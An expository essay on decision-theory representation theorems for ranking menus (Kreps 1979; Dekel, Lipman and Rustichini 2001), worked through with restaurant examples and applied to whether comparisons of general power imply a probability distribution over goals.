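# Preference for flexibility and menu-choice representation theorems, and what they imply about measuring general power

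## Ranking sets of options, and the question about power

In economics and decision theory, people have a preference for flexibility when they want to keep options open because they don't yet know which one they will want. Economists study this preference by looking at how people rank sets of options. They call a set a *menu* when someone will later pick exactly one option from it, such as the dishes at a restaurant or the careers that a degree leaves open.

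Most of the theory builds on two papers. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps worked out when a ranking of menus behaves as if it came from a person who is unsure of their future tastes and expects to choose the best available option once they know them. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended the result to menus of lotteries, which are options that yield each of several prizes with a stated probability. This let them say much more than Kreps could about which future tastes can be inferred from a ranking.

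People often say that money or high office gives a person power, without saying power to do what. If this general kind of power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, then comparing two positions by their power looks much like comparing two menus, and theorems about menus should apply. They seem to imply that anyone who compares positions coherently in this way has already assigned probabilities to goals, knowingly or not. Whether this follows depends on details of the theorems that are easy to overlook.

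### A restaurant now, a meal later

In the standard example, which goes back to Kreps, someone books a restaurant today for a dinner several months away. The booking fixes the menu, but the person doesn't choose a dish until that evening. The theory takes only the choice of menu as data, in the form of a *ranking of menus*. For any two menus, the ranking either places one above the other or ties them. It is also transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C).

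How menus should be ranked depends on the fact that the diner makes the second choice and gets only one dish. In their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) begin with two objects, x and y, where x is better, and ask how the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y} should compare. They find six answers, each sensible under some reading of what a set is. If a random device picks the outcome, an expected-utility maximizer ranks {x, y} between the other two. If the objects arrive together, like two members joining a committee, and both are unwelcome, {x, y} is the worst of the three. Neither reading applies to menu choice, because the diner can ignore an unwanted dish and order something else.

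A diner who already knows what they will want has a single ranking of dishes and cares only about the best dish a restaurant serves. If two restaurants merge their menus, the best dish on the merged menu was already on one of the originals, so the merged menu is exactly as good for this diner as the better of the two. The diner may prefer the merged menu to the worse original, but never strictly prefers it to both.

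The reverse also holds. Suppose a ranking of menus has the property Barberà and colleagues call extension robustness, meaning that whenever menu A is at least as good as menu B, adding all of B to A produces a menu that ties with A. We can rank dishes by their one-dish menus and list the dishes in any finite menu from best to worst as d1, d2, d3 and so on. Since {d1} is at least as good as {d2}, {d1, d2} ties with {d1}. So {d1, d2} is at least as good as {d3}, and {d1, d2, d3} also ties with {d1}. Repeating this step to the end of the list shows that the whole menu ties with its best dish. The ranking therefore compares menus by their best dishes, as a person with one settled taste would. The survey credits this result to Kreps too.

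### Steak and chicken

Now suppose the diner doesn't yet know which dish they will want that evening. They will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1. Getting the dish they want is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The diner will know their taste by the time they order, so a menu's value is the expected worth of the best dish on it.

| Menu | Best available if they want steak (0.9) | Best available if they want chicken (0.1) | Value of the menu |
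|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chicken only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Steak and chicken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The restaurant with both dishes is better than each of the others. A diner who had to commit to a dish today would readily choose steak, but would still give up anything worth less than 0.1 to have chicken on the menu. That 0.1 is the whole value of flexibility here, and it comes entirely from the one evening in ten when the diner would prefer chicken.

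This ranking violates the property from the single-taste case. Steak alone is at least as good as chicken alone, so a diner with one settled taste would have to rank the two-dish menu equal to steak alone, but here the two-dish menu is strictly better. So no single taste can produce the ranking, whatever its utilities, and at least two are needed. As Dekel and colleagues describe Kreps's idea, the desire for flexibility reveals the uncertainty about later preferences.

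How much an option adds to a menu depends on what else is on it. A third dish, soup, is worth 0.5 to the diner whichever taste turns up. A menu of steak and soup is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is more than steak alone, because the diner can fall back on soup on the chicken evenings. Adding soup to a menu of steak and chicken leaves the value at 1, because soup is never the diner's favourite. So we can't find a menu's value by giving each dish a fixed score and adding up the scores, which is why the formulas in the theory take a maximum for each taste before adding.

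The calculation shows that uncertainty about taste is enough to make the union strictly better, but other reasons could have the same effect. Barberà and colleagues mention a diner who knows their taste but worries that the kitchen may run out of steak, and another who values having a choice for its own sake. Both could rank the three menus exactly as in the table, so we cannot tell from the ranking alone which of these diners produced it.

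The economist Tjalling Koopmans wrote about the idea before Kreps, in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), a discussion paper that appeared in print in 1964. Koopmans later described it as an attempt to formalize a present preference for flexibility in future preferences, in a contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. In the recorded discussion, he spoke of a planner who accepts a sacrifice today to "leave open more doors in the future", for instance by building capital equipment that suits many kinds of production, even though more specialized equipment would be cheaper if the planner knew what the economy would later produce. Koopmans admitted that these speculations had not gone very far and expected the idea to be hard to formalize.

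### What a representation theorem is

In the steak and chicken case, we started with tastes and probabilities and derived a ranking. Kreps's theorem works in the opposite direction. We start with only the ranking, which places having both dishes available above steak alone, and steak alone above chicken alone. Without being told any tastes, utilities or probabilities, we want to know whether there are tastes and utilities that would produce this ranking through a formula of the same form.

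A *representation theorem* states that a ranking satisfies certain axioms, which are conditions on the ranking itself, if and only if some formula of a given type reproduces it. A formula reproduces a ranking of menus if it gives one menu a higher number than another exactly when the first menu ranks higher. The single-taste result above is a small representation theorem whose axiom is extension robustness and whose formula is the utility of the best dish. The axiom does not mention a taste, so the proof has to construct one from the comparisons between menus.

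Kreps's formula has the same ingredients with more than one taste:

V(A) = Σ max U(b, s), where the maximum runs over the options b in menu A and the sum runs over the tastes s.

An *additive representation* values a menu by taking the utility of its best option according to each taste and adding these utilities up. The theorem supplies both the tastes and the utilities U for any ranking of finite menus that satisfies Kreps's axioms. The more familiar axiom is *monotonicity*: a menu is at least as good as any menu contained in it. The formula has no probabilities in it, but Dekel and colleagues point out that one can treat the tastes as equally likely and read the sum as an expectation. Dividing each menu's total by the number of tastes then gives the expected value of the best later choice, without changing how the menus rank.

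Dekel and colleagues use a comparison with the statistician Leonard Savage to explain why one would want such a theorem instead of simply assuming that people have probabilities over their future tastes. Before Savage's work of 1954, John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight had argued forcefully that people behave differently when they know the odds and when they do not. Few readers would have been persuaded by a bare assertion that people facing unknown odds form probabilities anyway and treat them like known ones. Savage instead described the pattern of choices that corresponds to having such probabilities. Readers who find the pattern reasonable then have grounds for the assumption, and those who doubt it can look for the axiom that fails. Daniel Ellsberg did this when he traced aversion to unknown odds to one of Savage's conditions. Dekel and colleagues hoped their axioms would serve the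 same purpose, and thought it too early to tell whether they would end up supporting the assumption about future tastes or helping people to replace it.

Most representation theorems also have a second part, about uniqueness. Several formulas may reproduce the same ranking, and economists call the question of which features they all share *identification*. In Savage's theorem the probabilities are unique, and Dekel and colleagues count that as part of the theorem's appeal as a justification for talking about subjective probability.

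### From menus to general power

To apply this to power, we can treat a position as a menu and a goal as a taste. The philosopher Christian Tarsney does something close to treating positions as menus in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. Each complete plan for moving through the tree gives a lottery over those outcomes, so each point in the tree has a set of lotteries that the agent could still bring about from there. For an agent with given goals, reaching that point is worth the expected utility of the best lottery in the set, just as a menu is worth its best dish to a diner with a single taste.

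What remains is the case where the goals are not given, and general power is supposed to be about exactly that case. Write *goal distribution* for a probability distribution over goals. The inference then goes like this:

1. General power ranks positions by the options they offer.
2. A coherent ranking of this kind obeys the axioms of the menu-choice theorems.
3. Any ranking that obeys the axioms has a formula that gives the expected value of the best later choice.
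4. That formula contains a goal distribution.
5. So general power presupposes a goal distribution.

Each step looks plausible at first. The first matches how researchers already try to measure power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) takes power to be "the ability to achieve a range of goals" and averages over a distribution of them, while *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) aggregates a person's ability to attain each possible goal according to a list of axioms. The second step relies on the idea that someone who can do everything another person can do, and more, is surely not less powerful. This is monotonicity applied to positions instead of menus. Kreps's theorem seems to support the third step. The fourth seems plausible because the calculation in the steak and chicken case uses 0.9 and 0.1, and because Dekel and colleagues describe the chooser as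 acting as if with coherent beliefs about possible future preferences.

The fifth matters because it affects what people are disagreeing about when they compare power. Suppose two people disagree about whether a large fortune or a seat in the cabinet confers more power. If the inference is sound, and they agree on what each position would let its holder do, their dispute is about which goals are likely and how much success at each would count. They couldn't avoid this by using a measure of power that makes no assumptions about goals, because every coherent measure would make them, at least implicitly. If the inference fails, some coherent comparisons of power may not need probabilities over goals, and the two people could be disagreeing about something else.

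## Kreps's theorem: from a ranking of menus to a set of possible tastes

Kreps proves the theorem by constructing a set of tastes from the ranking, so we can ask whether someone who ranks menus this way must actually have those tastes.

### Two conditions on a ranking

Let X be a finite set of options, and suppose someone ranks all the menus we can form from it. Besides monotonicity, Kreps requires *ordinal submodularity*, which means that if adding some options to a menu gains nothing, then adding them to any larger menu that contains the first gains nothing either. If we write A ∪ B for the menu that merges A and B, the condition is that whenever A ties with A ∪ B, A ∪ C also ties with A ∪ B ∪ C, for any menu C.

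The diner who will want steak nine evenings in ten satisfies this axiom. Soup adds nothing to a menu of steak and chicken, so it can't add anything to a menu of steak, chicken and pasta either, however much the diner values pasta. The axiom applies only when the gain is exactly zero. Someone would violate it if they saw no use in adding a corkscrew to a shelf of tinned food but did once the shelf also held wine, which would be odd if they could take only one item from the shelf.

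Kreps's Theorem 1 states that a ranking of the menus from a finite set satisfies monotonicity and ordinal submodularity if and only if it has an additive representation V(A) = Σ max U(b, s), where the sum is over finitely many tastes s and each maximum is over the options b in menu A.

The easy direction of the theorem is that the formula implies the axioms. Adding options to a menu can't lower the best utility under any taste, so monotonicity holds. For ordinal submodularity, suppose that adding B to A leaves the total unchanged. The best utility can't have fallen under any taste, so it can't have risen under any either. This means that under every taste, A already had something at least as good as anything in B. The same is true after we add C to A, so adding B to that larger menu also leaves the total unchanged.

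### Building tastes out of ties

The other direction has to construct tastes from the ranking of menus alone. Kreps starts by saying that a menu A *dominates* a menu B when A ties with A ∪ B, so that adding B to A gains nothing. The survey *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) explains that someone who is indifferent to having one more option must believe that there is no possible future in which it is better than everything already on the menu. A higher rank is therefore not enough for domination. Steak alone ranks above chicken alone but doesn't dominate it, since the diner would gain from having chicken as well.

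If A dominates both B and C, then it dominates B ∪ C. Since A ties with A ∪ C, ordinal submodularity implies that adding C to the larger menu A ∪ B gains nothing, so A ∪ B ties with A ∪ B ∪ C. A ties with A ∪ B, so it also ties with A ∪ B ∪ C. The union of all the menus A dominates is therefore the largest menu it dominates. We call this union f(A), and it contains A and ties with A.

Applying f to f(A) adds nothing. If f(A) ties with f(A) ∪ B, then A also ties with f(A) ∪ B. By monotonicity, A ∪ B ranks between A and f(A) ∪ B, so it ties with both, which means B was already in f(A). Enlarging A never removes anything from f(A), again by ordinal submodularity. A function with these properties is a closure operator. *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications* (Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, 2022) restates the whole theorem in terms of closure operators. *Closure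 and preferences* (Chambers, Miller and Yenmez, 2020) shows that the link between Kreps's axiom and closure operators holds even when the ranking leaves some menus unranked.

A menu A is *closed* if f(A) = A, which means that adding any missing option would improve it. With steak, chicken and soup as the options, the menu of steak and chicken isn't closed, because it dominates soup, but the other six menus are.

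Kreps uses the closed menus themselves as tastes. Someone with taste s is content with any option outside s and equally disappointed by every option in it. In numbers, U(b, s) is 0 when b is outside s and some negative weight w(s) when b is inside. The best that menu A offers this person is 0 if A has anything outside s, and w(s) if A lies entirely within s. The value of a menu is then

V(A) = Σ w(s), where the sum runs over the closed menus s that contain A.

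A closed menu that contains A also contains f(A), so this formula always gives A and f(A) the same value, as it should.

Kreps then chooses the weights by induction, working down from the best menus to the worst. Suppose we have reached a closed menu s. Any closed menu t that strictly contains s ranks strictly above it, because otherwise s would dominate t and wouldn't be closed. So we have already fixed the weights on these larger menus, and w(s) is the only unknown in the value of s. We pick one target value for all the closed menus at this level of the ranking, lower than every value so far and low enough that each of these menus needs a negative weight to reach it. Then we set each weight to make up the difference and move to the next level. Since there are finitely many levels, the process ends.

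For the diner it goes as follows, with every target a whole number and as high as the rule allows.

| Closed menu s | What someone with taste s is content with | Total of the weights already fixed on larger closed menus | Weight w(s) | Value V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak, chicken, soup | Nothing | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Steak, soup | Chicken | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Steak | Chicken or soup | −2 | −1 | −3 |
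| Chicken, soup | Steak | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Soup | Steak or chicken | −5 | −1 | −6 |
| Chicken | Steak or soup | −4 | −3 | −7 |

The menu of steak and chicken gets −1, like the full menu. This order matches the one from the diner's actual tastes, under which the six closed menus are worth 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.1, but the tastes and their weights differ. The diner had two possible tastes, both with soup in the middle, and the construction replaces them with six all-or-nothing ones. It gives the taste for steak alone three times the weight of the taste for chicken alone, although the diner was nine times as likely to want steak. The proof therefore shows that some set of tastes reproduces the ranking, but it doesn't recover the tastes that produced it.

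### Three options ranked by number

The construction is at its most extravagant when the ranking is simplest. Take three options, a, b and c, and suppose someone prefers longer menus to shorter ones and is indifferent between menus of the same length. Any new option improves any menu, so no menu dominates anything outside itself, and all seven menus are closed. All seven become tastes. If we set every weight to −1, the value of a menu is minus the number of menus that contain it:

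- The menu of three is contained only in itself, so it gets −1.
- Each menu of two is contained in itself and in the full menu, so it gets −2.
- Each single option is contained in itself, two pairs and the full menu, so it gets −4.

Three of these tastes are for a single option (the taste {a, b} is a taste for c). Three more are for anything except one option, and someone with the last taste, {a, b, c}, finds all the options equally disappointing. We can keep only the three tastes for a single option and still rank the menus in the same order, with menus of three, two and one items getting 0, −1 and −2. To make this easier to read, we can add 1 to every utility. The favourite under each taste is then worth 1 and the other options 0, so a menu's value is the number of items on it. Dekel and colleagues use this version in their 1998 survey.

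So the ranking doesn't require us to attribute four of the seven tastes to the person who made it. It also doesn't determine the relative sizes of the gaps between values. Going from one item to two adds twice as much value as going from two to three under the seven tastes, but the same amount under the three.

### Why there are no probabilities, and why adding up costs nothing

Kreps leaves probabilities out of the formula because the ranking cannot determine them. Suppose the diner's tastes for steak and chicken are equally likely, instead of having probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the right dish is worth 1.8 on a steak evening and 0.2 on a chicken evening, instead of 1 on both. The three menus we can form from the two dishes keep the same values, because only the product of probability and utility enters the formula. Dekel and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the utilities depend on the taste,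 "hence there are no meaningful subjective probabilities".

An *aggregator* is a rule that turns a menu's best utilities under the various tastes into one value. Theorem 1 adds them up, but Kreps also considered *ordinal representations*, in which the aggregator can be any strictly increasing function. The easy half of the proof used only the fact that the total goes up when one taste's best utility rises and none falls. Any strictly increasing aggregator has this property, so any ranking that comes from one satisfies both axioms and, by Theorem 1, has an additive representation as well. For finite sets, then, the additive form doesn't tell us whether a person weighs tastes against each other the way an expected-utility maximizer weighs outcomes.

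Dekel and colleagues give an example of how strange this can look. Take three tastes, each of which makes one option worth 2 and the others worth 1. Multiply the best utilities under the tastes for a and b, then add the best utility under the taste for c. The full menu gets 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, {a, b} gets 5, the other two pairs get 4, and each single option gets 3. No weighted sum over these three tastes can reproduce that order: the single options tie, so the weights would have to be equal, and then all the pairs would tie too. But a plain sum over different tastes works:

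| Option | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Now the full menu gets 11, {a, b} gets 10, the other pairs get 9 and the single options get 7. If we could observe only how people ranked these menus, we couldn't tell someone who multiplied from someone who added.

Why adding always works is easier to see from another proof. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, derives Kreps's result simply, using a tool with the forbidding name of conjugate Möbius inversion. Möbius inversion in general recovers individual terms from sums of them. In Kreps's construction, the value of a menu is a sum of weights, so any numerical score for menus settles what the weights would have to be. With three options, all of whose menus are closed, the weight on the taste {a} is

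w({a}) = V({a}) − V({a, b}) − V({a, c}) + V({a, b, c}).

The construction needs this weight to be zero or negative, which means that adding c to {a, b} raises the score by no more than adding c to {a} does. Mathematicians call a score with such diminishing gains submodular, hence the name of Kreps's axiom. For the ranking by length, scoring menus of one, two and three items as 1, 2 and 3 gives a weight of 1 − 2 − 2 + 3 = 0, so the construction omits the taste. Scores of −4, −2 and −1 give it a weight of −1. Scores of 1, 2 and 4 give +1, which isn't allowed.

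But all three scores describe the same ranking, so we can use any of them. If a gain on a larger menu looks too big next to a gain on a smaller one, we can stretch the gaps at the bottom of the scale until it doesn't. Stretching fails only when the gain on the smaller menu is zero and the gain on the larger one is positive, and ordinal submodularity rules that out. With more options there are more weights to check, but Kreps's proof by induction uses the same stretching, one level at a time. *A note on preference for flexibility* (Modica 2002) derives the theorem another way, meant for teaching, and extends it to three periods, where people choose among sets of menus before they choose a menu.

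If we also let the formula subtract some tastes, we no longer need the axioms. Gorno (2011), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, proves that every ranking of menus from a finite set then has an additive representation. A subtracted taste represents a preference for commitment, as when someone would rather not have cake within reach because they know they would eat it. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique calculate that a ranking of menus from n options never needs more than 2 × (2ⁿ − 1) tastes, or 14 for three options. Because the formula can fit every possible ranking, we learn nothing about a person from the fact that it fits theirs. Kreps's version, where all the tastes count positively, at least excludes rankings that break either of the two axioms.

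### When there are infinitely many options

With infinitely many options, there may not be enough room to stretch the scale. The axioms are also too weak in this setting. Suppose someone ranks every infinite menu above every finite one and is otherwise indifferent. This ranking satisfies both axioms. But adding any single option to a finite menu doesn't improve it, so no taste can put any option above the best one already on that menu. Adding all the options at once therefore shouldn't improve the menu either, yet this person prefers the larger menu. The set f(A) still exists, but A no longer ties with it. A theorem for infinite sets therefore has to assume more than monotonicity and ordinal submodularity.

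Kreps showed that a ranking can have an ordinal representation but no additive one whose sums or integrals are finite. For example, suppose a restaurant could stock one beer and an endless series of wines numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each better than the one before. A customer compares lists by their best wine and uses beer only to break ties. An endless list of wines has no best wine, but the customer ranks it above every finite list. So wines 1 to n rank below the same wines with beer, which rank below wines 1 to n + 1.

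This customer's ranking has an ordinal representation with only two tastes, one for good wine and one for beer. We can score a list 1 − 1/2ⁿ if its best wine is number n, add 1/2ⁿ⁺² if it also has beer, and give endless lists 1 without beer and 2 with it. The score depends only on the list's value under each taste, which is the maximum utility of its items, or the least upper bound if the list is endless. The score rises whenever one of these values rises and the other doesn't fall.

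Suppose there were an additive representation, with any set of tastes. Under each taste, beer adds the amount, if any, by which it beats the best wine on the list. That amount never grows as the list gets longer. Let d be the total value beer adds to the endless list of wines. The customer strictly prefers the endless list with beer, so d is above zero, and beer adds at least d to every shorter list. Adding wine n + 1 to wines 1 to n is better than adding beer, so each new wine adds more than d. After n new wines, the value has risen by more than n × d. The endless list is better than all of these lists, so its value can't be finite.

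The customer here gives one taste absolute priority over another. An additive formula can represent this when the cellar is finite, by giving the taste for wine enough weight that even the smallest improvement in wine outweighs beer, but in an infinite cellar no finite weight is large enough. Using a sum therefore does require an assumption, though it matters only when there are infinitely many options.

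### Which collections of tastes fit

Back in the finite case, we have already seen two collections of tastes for the ranking by length, one of them contained in the other. It would be comforting if every collection that fits had a common core, which we could then call the person's real tastes. Dekel and colleagues show that there may be none. Their example uses the same ranking of menus from three options, with these two sets of utilities:

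| Option | Set 1, taste 1 | Set 1, taste 2 | Set 1, taste 3 | Set 2, taste 1 | Set 2, taste 2 | Set 2, taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Summing the best utilities over set 1 gives menus of one, two and three items the values 4, 5 and 6. Set 2 gives 3, 5 and 6. Both sets reproduce the ranking, yet they have no taste in common. Someone with the tastes in set 1 will have one favorite and be indifferent between the other two options, while someone with those in set 2 will rank all three without ties. Combining all six tastes gives another representation of the same ranking.

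Kreps's Theorem 2 addresses this looseness by characterizing the changes to a collection of tastes that preserve the ranking. Dekel and colleagues remark that there seems to be no simple or useful way to describe those changes. But if we allow any strictly increasing aggregator, there is a reasonably simple test for whether a collection fits the ranking. It must reproduce the domination relation, meaning that A dominates B exactly when the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B under every taste in the collection.

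Suppose a collection fits, meaning that it represents the ranking with a strictly increasing aggregator. Then A ties with A ∪ B only if adding B raises no taste's best utility, so the collection passes the test. Conversely, suppose a collection passes. If A does at least as well as B under every taste, A dominates B, so A ties with A ∪ B and by monotonicity ranks at least as high as B. If A also does strictly better under some taste, then B doesn't dominate A, so A ∪ B ranks strictly above B, and so does A. The ranking therefore never goes against what all the tastes agree on, and some strictly increasing aggregator produces it.

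A collection of tastes passes the test for the ranking by length if and only if each option is the strict favourite under at least one taste. Otherwise, adding that option to the other two would gain nothing. Leaving out complete indifference, there are 12 ways to order three options when ties are allowed. Each option is the strict favourite in three of them, and in the remaining three, two options tie for the top. We need at least one of the three tastes that favour each option, which leaves 7 possibilities per option, and we can include or omit each of the three tastes with a tie at the top, which gives 8 more possibilities. So 7 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 2,744 different collections of tastes fit this one ranking of seven menus.

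They all imply the same useful additions to each menu, because domination is part of the ranking. The ranking also determines the smallest number of tastes needed, and Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show how to find that number. We list the closed menus and cross out any that is the overlap of other closed menus. The smallest number of tastes is the size of the largest group of remaining menus in which none contains another. In the ranking by length, each single option is the overlap of two pairs, so we cross out the single options. The three pairs remain, and none contains another, so three is the smallest number of tastes.

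For steak, chicken and soup, the smallest collection has two tastes, and we can work out what they are. Steak and chicken must each be the strict favourite under some taste. Soup must be better than steak under some taste and better than chicken under another, but it can never be the strict favourite, since it adds nothing to a menu that has both. With only two tastes, one must rank steak first, then soup, then chicken, and the other must rank them in reverse. These are the diner's actual tastes. Choosing the smallest collection can therefore recover a person's actual tastes, but it doesn't do so reliably. In the ranking by length, each of the three tastes can order its two losing options either way or tie them, so there are 27 smallest collections. A person with many possible tastes may also produce a ranking that a few tastes would explain just as well.

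Dekel and colleagues thought the indeterminacy was a serious problem. Kreps's theorem allows thousands of rival sets of tastes, whereas Savage's gives unique probabilities, so there is much weaker reason to say that a person acts as if they had one particular set in mind. It also seems hopeless to look for a person's probabilities over their future tastes when we can't tell what those tastes are. We can't measure how uncertain someone is by counting their tastes either, because three tastes and six can give the same ranking, as the example shows. The problem is worse when the formula may subtract tastes. In another of their examples, a taste must count positively in one representation of a ranking and negatively in another, so we couldn't even say whether the person wants to satisfy that taste or guard against it.

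The same goes for someone who compares two positions by what each would let its holder do. If their ranking satisfies Kreps's axioms, we can always write down goals that explain it, but entirely different goals could explain it equally well. To argue that the ranking commits them to particular goals, we would need richer comparisons than menus of definite options allow, which is why Dekel and colleagues put lotteries on the menus.

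## The extension to menus of lotteries by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

The two sets of tastes that fit the ranking by length give the same ranking of all seven menus of a, b and c, so we can't tell them apart using those menus alone. Dekel and colleagues therefore let menus contain lotteries, such as an even chance of b or c. They assume that a lottery's value under each taste is its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

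Dekel and colleagues separate the two sets using a menu with two options: a for certain, and an even chance of b or c. They consider adding a third option, an even chance of a or b.

| Taste (utilities of a, b and c) | a for certain | Even chance of b or c | Even chance of a or b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1: 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Set 1: 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Set 1: 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
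| Set 2: 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Set 2: 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Set 2: 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Under the tastes in set 1, the new lottery is never better than the best old option, so adding it leaves the menu's value at 5. Under set 2, the lottery is the best option for the taste with utilities 1, 2 and 0, so adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. Two people who ranked all seven original menus alike can therefore disagree about menus of lotteries.

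Lotteries also make the theory more realistic. Dekel and colleagues point out that a diner who orders a dish doesn't know how it will be spiced or how hot it will arrive, so even an ordinary menu offers something like lotteries. Positions do too, since a cabinet seat gives its holder a good chance of passing a law rather than a guarantee. This is why Tarsney already describes a position by the set of lotteries its holder could bring about.

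### Mixing menus

The main axiom is about mixtures of menus. The mixture λA + (1 − λ)C contains every lottery that gives one item from A with probability λ and one item from C with probability 1 − λ. For example, an equal mixture of a menu of steak and chicken with a menu of soup alone has two items, an even chance of steak or soup and an even chance of chicken or soup.

*Independence* for menus is the condition that if A ranks above B, then λA + (1 − λ)C ranks above λB + (1 − λ)C, for every menu C and every λ greater than 0 and at most 1.

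Dekel and colleagues argue for this in two steps. Suppose a diner prefers menu A to menu B, and a coin toss gives them A on heads and menu C on tails. Replacing A with B would make the diner worse off on heads and change nothing on tails, so they should prefer the toss between A and C to the toss between B and C. This is the standard argument for independence in expected-utility theory, with menus in place of prizes.

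But a mixture of menus differs from a coin toss between them in the order of events. With the toss, the diner learns which menu they have and then orders. With the mixture, they order first and the coin falls afterwards. The argument therefore has to show that the order makes no difference. In the example with steak, chicken and soup, heads gives the menu of steak and chicken, and tails gives the menu of soup. If the coin falls first, a diner who wants steak that evening will order it on heads and have soup on tails, which gives an even chance of steak or soup. If they order first, they choose between an even chance of steak or soup and an even chance of chicken or soup. They will pick the lottery with steak, provided their taste that evening obeys expected utility. They therefore get the same lottery either way, and the same holds on evenings when they want chicken.

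This reasoning assumes that the diner is sure they will follow expected utility whatever they turn out to want, and that they don't care whether the coin is tossed before or after they order. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, similarly describe the axiom as the usual independence axiom combined with indifference to when uncertainty resolves. But a diner who has to buy wine between ordering and eating would rather have the coin tossed early. Dekel and colleagues present the argument as describing how a fully rational person would rank menus. They add that such a person needs to know only that something might make them want chicken, not what it might be.

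The independence axiom seems reasonable for positions at first. Suppose a cabinet seat confers more power than a governorship, and a reform may abolish whichever post someone holds and leave them with an ordinary job. If the reform is equally likely to abolish either post, independence requires that the cabinet seat still rank above the governorship.

Independence also implies *indifference to randomization*, which means that a menu is exactly as good as its convex hull, the larger menu we get by letting the person randomize over its items. For a menu of two lotteries, p and q, we can picture the convex hull as the line segment from p to q. Suppose we mix the pair {p, q} half and half with the segment. Mixing p with the points of the segment gives the half nearer to p, and mixing q with them gives the other half, so the mixture is the whole segment. If the pair ranked above the segment, then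 by independence this mixture would rank above a half-and-half mixture of the segment with itself. But both mixtures are the segment, which can't rank above itself. The same argument shows that the pair can't rank below the segment. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) give a full proof in *Supplement to “Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space”*, where they extend this to menus of any size by giving the original menu a smaller share of the mixture.

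### Two prizes

If there are only two prizes, we can prove the whole theorem in a few lines. Let the prizes be steak and chicken. A lottery is then a probability of steak, and a menu is a set of such probabilities. Since randomizing over the lotteries in a menu adds nothing to its value, only the lowest probability l and the highest probability h matter, so we can treat every menu as an interval [l, h]. Steak alone is [1, 1], chicken alone is [0, 0], and the menu with both is [0, 1].

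The expected utility of a lottery changes at a constant rate as the probability of steak goes up, so there are only two possible tastes apart from complete indifference: wanting that probability as high as possible, or wanting it as low as possible. The best the menu offers a steak lover is a probability h of steak, and the best it offers a chicken lover is 1 − l of chicken.

When we mix two intervals, we mix their endpoints. Half of [0.2, 0.4] and half of [0.6, 1], for instance, make [0.4, 0.7]. If the ranking satisfies independence and a continuity condition, then a general theorem about mixtures, the one that gives ordinary expected utility when the objects are lotteries, supplies a value V that mixes in the same way, so that a half-and-half mixture of two menus is worth the average of their values. Since an interval has only two endpoints, V must be a constant plus some multiple of h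 and some multiple of l. With a convenient choice of the constant, we can write it as

V([l, h]) = a·h + b·(1 − l).

Raising h or lowering l adds lotteries to the menu, so monotonicity requires that neither change lower the menu's value, and so a and b can't be negative. Every monotone ranking that satisfies independence and continuity has this form with a and b non-negative, and every such formula produces a ranking with these properties.

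The diner who will want steak nine evenings in ten has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The three menus of definite dishes could have shown us only that a is larger than b and that both are positive. Lotteries also reveal the ratio of a to b. If a menu offers only an even chance of steak or chicken, raising the best available chance of steak by one percentage point adds 0.009 to the menu's value, and so does raising the best available chance of chicken by nine points. A diner indifferent between these two improvements must have a equal to nine times b, though we can't tell how much of that ratio comes from wanting steak more often and how much from wanting it more strongly.

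Some monotone rankings don't have this form. Suppose a menu is worth its best chance of steak times its best chance of chicken, or h × (1 − l), where h and l are the highest and lowest chances of steak it offers. Steak alone and chicken alone are both worth 0. By independence, a menu offering only an even chance of steak or chicken should tie with them, but it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When Kreps's menus contained only definite options, we could always replace the multiplication with a sum over some other collection of tastes. With two prizes and expected utility, there are no other tastes to use. So someone who claims that a ranking must have an additive formula has to defend independence as well as monotonicity.

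### From menus to weights on tastes

With more prizes the proof follows the same plan, but a menu has many more edges than an interval has endpoints, and there are infinitely many possible tastes. Dekel and colleagues begin by replacing each menu with its convex hull, including any limit points. This doesn't change the menu's place in the ranking. It also doesn't change the highest expected utility the menu offers under any taste, because a random choice between lotteries never has a higher expected utility than the best of them.

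Next they describe each menu by what it offers every possible taste. A taste is a list of utilities, one for each prize. Adding a constant to the list or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which lotteries it favours, so we can keep a single list for each taste by requiring the utilities to sum to 0 and their squares to sum to 1. Two prizes then leave two tastes, as we saw, and three prizes leave a circle of them. If s is such a list and β(b) is the probability that lottery β gives prize b, the *support function* of a menu A is

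σ_A(s) = max Σ β(b)·s_b,

where the sum runs over the prizes and the maximum over the lotteries β in A. If we draw the menu as a shape, the support function measures how far the shape extends in each direction. For the interval [l, h] it takes just two values, which rise with h and with 1 − l.

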